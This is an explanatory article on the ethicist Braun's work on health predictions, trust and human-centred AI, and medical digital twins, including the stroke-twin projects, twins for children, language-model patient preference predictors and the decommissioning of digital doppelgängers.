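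Braun would allow health predictions, but he thinks patients should have the right to refuse a warning or even a risk estimate, and the right to control how others use predictions about them. Patients should also be able to rely on institutions to help them enforce both rights. He wants hospitals and insurers to define where they will be "blind" to particular predictions. He also wants the EU to make its rules on medical devices, AI and health data work together, and to check regularly that they do, because officials have debated them separately.

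The two gaps call for conflicting remedies. An insurer that does not know the patient's stroke risk cannot use it against her, but it also cannot use it as grounds to pay for preventive treatment. A doctor might certify that she qualifies without passing on the figure. Braun's proposal allows this, since institutions would choose which predictions to ignore. But even the certificate would reveal that she is at high risk, so she would still need a rule against raising her premium.

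Some researchers are less worried about linking insurance to behaviour. *The ethics of behaviour based insurance models* (2025) proposes reducing discrimination in bonus programmes by making them easier to join and setting targets that suit each person's circumstances. But it accepts that tying premiums to behaviour might weaken solidarity with people at high risk, which is Braun's main concern. Better targets would make such a scheme fairer to people who try to meet them, but those who cannot or will not take part would still pay more.

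EU law has since met part of Braun's demand. The regulation creating the European Health Data Space, in force since March 2025, lets people opt out of the reuse of their health records for purposes such as research, with some exceptions. It also bars recipients of the reused data from using them to offer anyone worse insurance terms. It does not specify when a prediction should entitle a healthy person to health care. CORDIS's *Health Simulations*, the report on Braun's digital twins project, credits the commentary with influencing European policy discussions but gives no example.

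### Is there a formula for trust?

The patient also needs some reason to trust the stroke software. In 2021 Braun, Bleher and Hummel published *A Leap of Faith* in the *Hastings Center Report*, on whether there is a formula for "trustworthy" AI. In a 2025 commentary, Braun writes that turning trust into criteria for health care or for a technology is not a bad idea, so long as nobody believes that the criteria can guarantee trust. He also thinks that a great deal of solidarity may be a bad sign, because people often stand by one another when institutions have treated them unjustly and they no longer trust those institutions. Acts of solidarity can in turn create new trust.

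A regulator might object that it can only work with criteria, because it can test whether software predicts strokes accurately for men and women alike but not whether patients feel safe. Braun's view allows for such tests, and they matter because people can trust a bad system. A patient can learn from a certificate how the software performed, but whether she relies on the software will also depend on how the hospital has treated her before, which the software's developers cannot change.

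Ethicists have a similar problem when they try to put principles into practice. Bleher and Braun addressed it in 2023 by comparing the views of theory and practice in three approaches to AI ethics.

### Which human is at the centre?

"Human-centred AI" has become about as popular a term as digital sovereignty. Ryan (2024), in *We're only human after all*, counted more than 1,600 academic texts that use the approach and 27 universities with laboratories devoted to it. He also found that Microsoft, the G7 and the World Bank use the term. It sounds hard to oppose, since few people would want AI that puts human concerns last.

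In *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, Braun and Meacham (2024) ask what idea of the human lies behind human-centred AI. They base their criticism on the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who used "the inhuman" in two senses. One is a technological and economic system that shapes people to suit its own development. The other is something unfinished in each person, most visible in childhood, that such a system never fully absorbs. Braun and Meacham argue that a richer account of human-centred AI should include the performativity, vulnerability and novelty of Lyotard's inhuman. In Lyotard's work, performativity usually refers to judging things by how efficiently they perform.

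They link these dimensions to social recognition, the theme of Braun's thesis, and to epistemic injustice, which people suffer when others wrongly discount what they know. A patient suffers this injustice if she says that something is wrong and the doctor dismisses her because the stroke software gave her a low score. This could happen even if the software passes as human-centred because its display is clear and the doctor can overrule it. A designer who thought only of a competent user at a screen would probably not notice the injustice.

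Ryan, another critic of human-centred AI, draws on Michel Foucault to dispute the assumptions that humans are not yet at the centre of AI and that merging humans with AI is desirable. Guest (2026), in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, also thinks that humans are already central, and wants the field to recognise when AI displaces human skills and to act on it. Guest holds that AI systems do not have human values of their own accord and that people have to keep upholding those values.

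Guest's demand is easier to apply than Braun and Meacham's. A hospital can check whether its junior doctors still learn to recognise the signs of a stroke, but it would struggle to measure whether its software leaves room for novelty. But checking skills would not help a patient whose doctor ignores her, because a fully trained doctor can ignore her too. Braun and Meacham's criticism covers this case, and they want to improve human-centred AI rather than abandon the term.

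## What do Braun's projects on digital twins in medicine ask, and what have they found?

Braun's projects examine when a digital twin may stand in for a patient, and what control the patient needs over it. A digital twin is a computer simulation of a patient's organ, body function or traits, fed with that patient's data and used to predict or test. The results so far are mostly conceptual: conditions for using twins fairly, an attempt to extend them to children, and proposals for simulations that imitate a person's mind. Nobody in these projects has yet reported how patients fare with their own twins.

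### How a twin could help after a stroke

Suppose a clot blocks an artery in a man's brain. His doctors can try to dissolve it with a drug, pull it out through a thin tube, or do both. Each option has risks, and they can't try them all on him to see which works best.

With a digital twin, doctors could try the treatments on a model of the patient. Software would reconstruct his arteries from scans, add measurements such as blood pressure, and calculate how much blood reaches each part of the brain. It would then repeat the calculation for each treatment and estimate how much tissue would survive. Where his own data are insufficient, it would rely on patterns from other patients.

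An ordinary simulation could do this much, but for Braun a twin is different because it keeps receiving data. New scans and monitor readings would correct the man's model after treatment, and the model could warn his doctors of a second stroke. Its developers would have to keep checking that it still matched him.

GEMINI is a European project, running from 2024 to 2029, to build digital twins for patients with strokes and brain haemorrhages and later bring them into clinical practice. It has 19 partners in twelve countries. According to the University of Bonn's *Research Projects*, Braun's ethics team is still studying how much agency a simulation may or should have in an emergency. The question is urgent in a stroke because the patient may be unable to speak and the doctors have little time to question a recommendation.

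### In what sense does the twin represent him?

Braun set out his main argument in a single-author article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in 2021. He argues that a digital twin represents a person when it works as a surrogate for that person or an organ in a particular context. Andrew Barnhart, a researcher in Braun's group, later adopted this definition in *Digitizing Dignity* (2025).

A digital twin used as a surrogate has to correspond to what it replaces. Braun's example is a simulated heart on which surgeons test an operation before operating on the real one. How precise the simulation must be depends on its use, because a bad forecast about athletic training usually does less harm than one about cancer. Patients must be able to find out about possible bias and every planned use of their twin. Clinicians need to know the data and methods behind it so they can judge whether it meets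 the standards of evidence-based medicine.

Even a precise digital twin can fail as a representative of the patient. Drawing on the philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, Braun argues that someone who acts in another person's name may end up replacing them, as when a relative decides for a person with dementia and, despite the best intentions, no longer does what that person would want. Prediction adds to the risk. If a twin one day warns a woman of heart disease, she may be able to prevent it, but the warning will change her life whether or not she wanted to hear it.

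The French theorist Jean Baudrillard thought that simulations threaten the difference between the real and the imaginary. Braun replies that a digital twin need not displace the person it represents, provided that person can change, interrupt or end the representation. He compares the twin to a prosthesis, which can extend what people can do and helps or harms them depending on whether it works as they want. He also follows Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that even our own bodies are never simply ours, since others see, touch and overlook them.

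Braun admits that the comparison is imperfect. A twin draws on data from whole populations, so the patient can hardly foresee what it will infer. It also has no body that the patient can see or touch. Braun suggests giving it one, perhaps as an avatar or a hologram, because people respond more directly to something present in the room and can therefore control it better. This is the weakest step in the argument. An avatar might remind the stroke patient that he has a twin, but it would not explain the twin's inferences, and a friendly face could win more trust than the model deserves. Nyholm (2021) devoted a commentary to the underlying comparison, under the title *Should a medical digital twin be viewed as an extension of the patient's body?*

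Braun wants people to have dynamic (adjustable) consent and to choose the kind of simulation and whether doctors use it for treatment, prediction or both. Without such control, a twin may become a tool of surveillance. He thinks control over how a twin is used matters more than who owns it, as with health data. He also calls for a decent minimum of access for everyone and for more public participation in a field that private companies dominated.

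### Is control enough?

Eight scholars responded, among them Daniel Tigard, who denies that technology creates responsibility gaps. In *Ethics of digital twins*, Braun (2021) answered them together and grouped the open points into four challenges, beginning with anthropological ones. He continued to approach the whole subject from the perspective of representation.

Several critics doubted that patient control could do so much. Some pointed out that people often exercise it only after they have lost some freedom, and that the company running the twin also has control.

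Mittelstadt (2021), in *The near-term ethical challenges of digital twins*, thought twins acting on a patient's behalf were a remote prospect and worried about simpler problems. Doctors may believe the twin rather than the patient because it seems more objective. They may also act on predictions that are not good enough. He asked how accurate a model must be before it justifies removing a healthy woman's breast. Patients leave things out when they talk to doctors, and these errors would carry through into their twins. Monitoring patients more closely would improve the data but reduce their privacy and credibility.

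For the man with the stroke, Mittelstadt's worry matters most, because he could consent to everything and still lose brain tissue if the model was wrong about his arteries. Braun requires precision but doesn't say how doctors should decide whether a twin is precise enough for a given use.

### Children who cannot consent

Krutzinna (2021), in *Simulating (some) individuals in a connected world*, argued that if a twin is legitimate only when the person controls it through dynamic consent, then young children and people with severe impairments must either go without one or have someone else control it for them. Going without denies them a possible benefit, while control by someone else brings back the risk that a representative replaces the person. Krutzinna also objected that the knock on the door makes individuals responsible for their health, although many people cannot afford better food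 or a less stressful life.

Braun and Krutzinna then worked on the problem together in *Digital twins and the ethics of health decision-making concerning children* (2022). They imagine Maria, who answers a child protection hotline and must decide whether to intervene for a girl called Lucy. Maria has to decide quickly, relying on the caller's account and her own experience. She often knows almost nothing about Lucy's health, and Lucy has no say in the decision.

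Some agencies have tried predictive algorithms. In Allegheny County in the United States, the developers lacked data on actual maltreatment, so their model predicted which families other people would report, and in effect treated poverty as bad parenting. A twin would instead combine Lucy's medical records with current readings from sensors she wears. It could show Maria how much stress Lucy is under and simulate how her health might develop in different family arrangements. It could also store what Lucy has said, so she would not have to repeat it to one adult after another.

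Braun and Krutzinna concede that this is surveillance, but argue that child protection already intrudes deeply on children's privacy and bodily integrity, and relies on poor information. More monitoring could therefore sometimes protect a child's rights better. Their conditions are that the twin stays up to date with Lucy's health and preferences, that she can withdraw information, and that she gains more control as she grows up. A standing commission would oversee data security, encryption could limit access to cases of suspicion or pending decisions, and the adults would remain responsible.

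These conditions only partly answer Krutzinna's objection. Braun and Krutzinna suggest that parents or guardians could hold the password, but in a child protection case the parents may be under suspicion. A sensor can also detect that Lucy is stressed without showing why. To predict how she would do in another family, the developers would need evidence about children who had moved, because data from her present home cannot show this. Many of the technical requirements were also unmet when Braun and Krutzinna wrote. In *Digital twins for children with rare diseases*, März, Baumgartner and colleagues (2025) have since mapped the legal and ethical issues for a narrower group of patients.

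### What SIMTWIN has produced

Braun's largest project on the subject is SIMTWIN, for which the European Research Council granted 1.5 million euros over five years. It began in June 2023. When the University of Bonn announced the grant in November 2022, it listed four sets of questions:

- How does our understanding of health and disease change when a digital twin accompanies us?
- Who should own the digital body, and who should have what kind of control over it?
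- What happens to people's self-image when they interact with their digital body?
- Do different twins need different rules, and who has a right to see personal predictions?

The answers are meant to lead to an integrated theory of health simulations and practical ways of controlling them, but both are still goals. The first report, which CORDIS published for the period to November 2025, highlights four publications. One is Braun's commentary on solidarity gaps. Two others, on predicting patients' wishes and on shutting down simulations of dead people, extend the idea of a twin from the body to the mind. The fourth, a commentary by Barnhart alone, treats disability as an interaction between people and their surroundings rather than a fixed defect. On that view, a twin that modelled only a woman's body would omit the stairs that keep her out of a building.

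The report also lists work on digital sovereignty and human-centred AI, conference talks, public discussions over a shared meal, and a lecture series with thirteen speakers so far. The only empirical study it lists is about sensors. The question about self-image in particular will be hard to answer without talking to people who have lived with a digital twin.

Younger members of the group are extending the theory. In *Digitizing Dignity*, Barnhart argues that a twin has no dignity of its own but symbolises the patient's, much as donated tissue does, so people who handle a twin are dealing with more than data. Giuseppe Comerci, a doctoral student, is reviewing the ethics of simulated brains. His preliminary findings, presented in PhilTech Talks' *Digital Brain Twins*, include risks to patients' identity and agency and complications in end-of-life decisions for people with disorders of consciousness.

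### Predicting what a patient would want

A model of the stroke patient's arteries may show which treatment saves the most tissue, but not whether he would want to survive with severe brain damage. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different kind of twin for such decisions. Braun is one of its twelve authors.

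They start with the case of a 26-year-old woman, S, who is in a persistent vegetative state six months after her heart stopped. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. In many countries, relatives in this position are supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. Studies suggest that when the medically right course is unclear, relatives guess this correctly only slightly more often than they would by chance.

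An older proposal is to survey the public and predict S's wishes from her age, sex and similar facts. The survey might show that most young women like her would refuse the feeding. Earp and colleagues would instead take a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and train it further on text by or about S. This could include emails, social media posts, health records and answers to questionnaires. Her relatives' answers could fill gaps. Developers could make the model rely more on medical material by training it on that material more often. The model would then estimate whether S would want the feeding, how she would want others to make the decision, and how sure she would be. It might predict that S, unlike most women of her age, would want the feeding.

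Some critics say that a machine cannot respect S's autonomy because it does not appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues call this a double standard. If her husband correctly reported what she had told him last week, nobody would ask whether he fully understood why she thought so. But her parents could question him about the conversation. They could question the model's answer similarly only if they saw the statements it relied on, and Earp and colleagues regard showing those statements as perhaps the most important improvement to aim for.

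S might also have hated a computer reading her old posts. Earp and colleagues would let people refuse the predictor or exclude particular sources. That requires planning ahead, and the predictor is most useful for people who did not. For them, the article lists options from consent by relatives to not using the predictor at all, but does not choose among them.

Other patients want their family to decide. But in one study, only 21.8 per cent still gave priority to family involvement after learning that relatives often do not know what patients want. Earp and colleagues would at first leave the decision with whoever has legal authority, and they think a prediction could relieve relatives of the feeling that everything depends on them.

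The hardest objection concerns accuracy, because nobody can ask the patient whether the prediction is right. Researchers could compare predictions with the answers people gave to imaginary cases while they were well, but people may choose differently in a real one. Relatives' guesses have the same problem, so testing them alongside the predictor could at least show which does better. Language models also tend to give answers in an equally confident tone whether or not those answers are well founded, and a tired family might defer to them. Earp and colleagues do not want clinics to use the predictor until it can state how uncertain its predictions are.

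When they wrote, they knew of no such system that anyone had built and formally tested. Their evidence came from models that imitated philosophers' writing or predicted people's film ratings, and they admit that going from these tasks to life-or-death decisions is a big step. The titles of two later articles show how far opinions still differ: *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026), where "P4" is short for the personalized predictor, and *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026).

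### Shutting down a simulated person

In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) argue that a model trained on someone's letters and posts could carry on some of that person's projects and relationships after their death, but would probably not continue their experience, because current language models are generally thought not to be conscious.

Barnhart, Comerci and Braun (2025), in *Bytes the Dust*, ask how to end this afterlife. They define "decommissioning" as withdrawing a doppelgänger, dismantling it or making it unable to serve its original aims. They suggest the right way to do this may depend on whether we see the doppelgänger as a proxy that stands in for the person or as an extension of personhood.

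A novelist's doppelgänger might answer letters from readers after her death. If it is a proxy, her heirs might end its task much as they would dismiss an agent. If it is an extension of her, deleting it looks more like disposing of her remains, and her wishes should count for more. Braun's 2021 article described the digital twin both as a surrogate and as something like a prosthesis. The difference hardly matters while the patient is alive and in control, but after death it could determine whether the heirs may delete the doppelgänger, preserve it or put it to a new use.

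### Sensors, pregnancy and certainty

Contactless sensors could provide the steady supply of data that digital twins of the body need. EmpkinS, the research centre in Erlangen, uses radio and other waves to connect sensor readings from outside the body with processes inside it. Braun's team studies how predictions from such sensors affect norms of health and disease, and procedures such as consent. A patient can take off a smartwatch but may not notice a radar sensor in the room. The German Research Foundation funds the centre. The University of Bonn lists a first funding period from 2021 to 2025 in a programme planned for twelve years.

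The team has also asked people what they think of the technology, in a qualitative study titled *Exploring Attitudes Toward AI-Based Contactless Sensors in Health Among Five Stakeholder Groups* (Hille, Bleher and colleagues, 2026; preprint 2025). Earlier research had concentrated on patients and medical staff and neglected researchers, political actors and the general public. CORDIS describes the findings only as insights into ethical and social concerns. A qualitative study can reveal concerns that developers had missed, but it can't show how common they are. The team also built an online tool, *SENSAI*, to present the attitudes it found.

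SMART Start, one of two German projects that have ended, ran from 2020 to 2024 with funding from the health ministry. It examined how data from fitness trackers and smartwatches could support regular check-ups in pregnancy. The ethics team worked with doctors, computer scientists, psychologists and health economists. Hannah Bleher also co-wrote a 2024 analysis of the features, scientific guidance and commercialisation of smartphone pregnancy apps.

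CwiC, short for "Coping with Certainty", ran from 2020 to 2023 with funding from the research ministry. Braun led the ethical part, Steffen Augsberg in Gießen the legal part and Nora Szech in Karlsruhe the behavioural economics part. They started from the idea that people's recognition of one another is closely linked to their shared uncertainty about the future.
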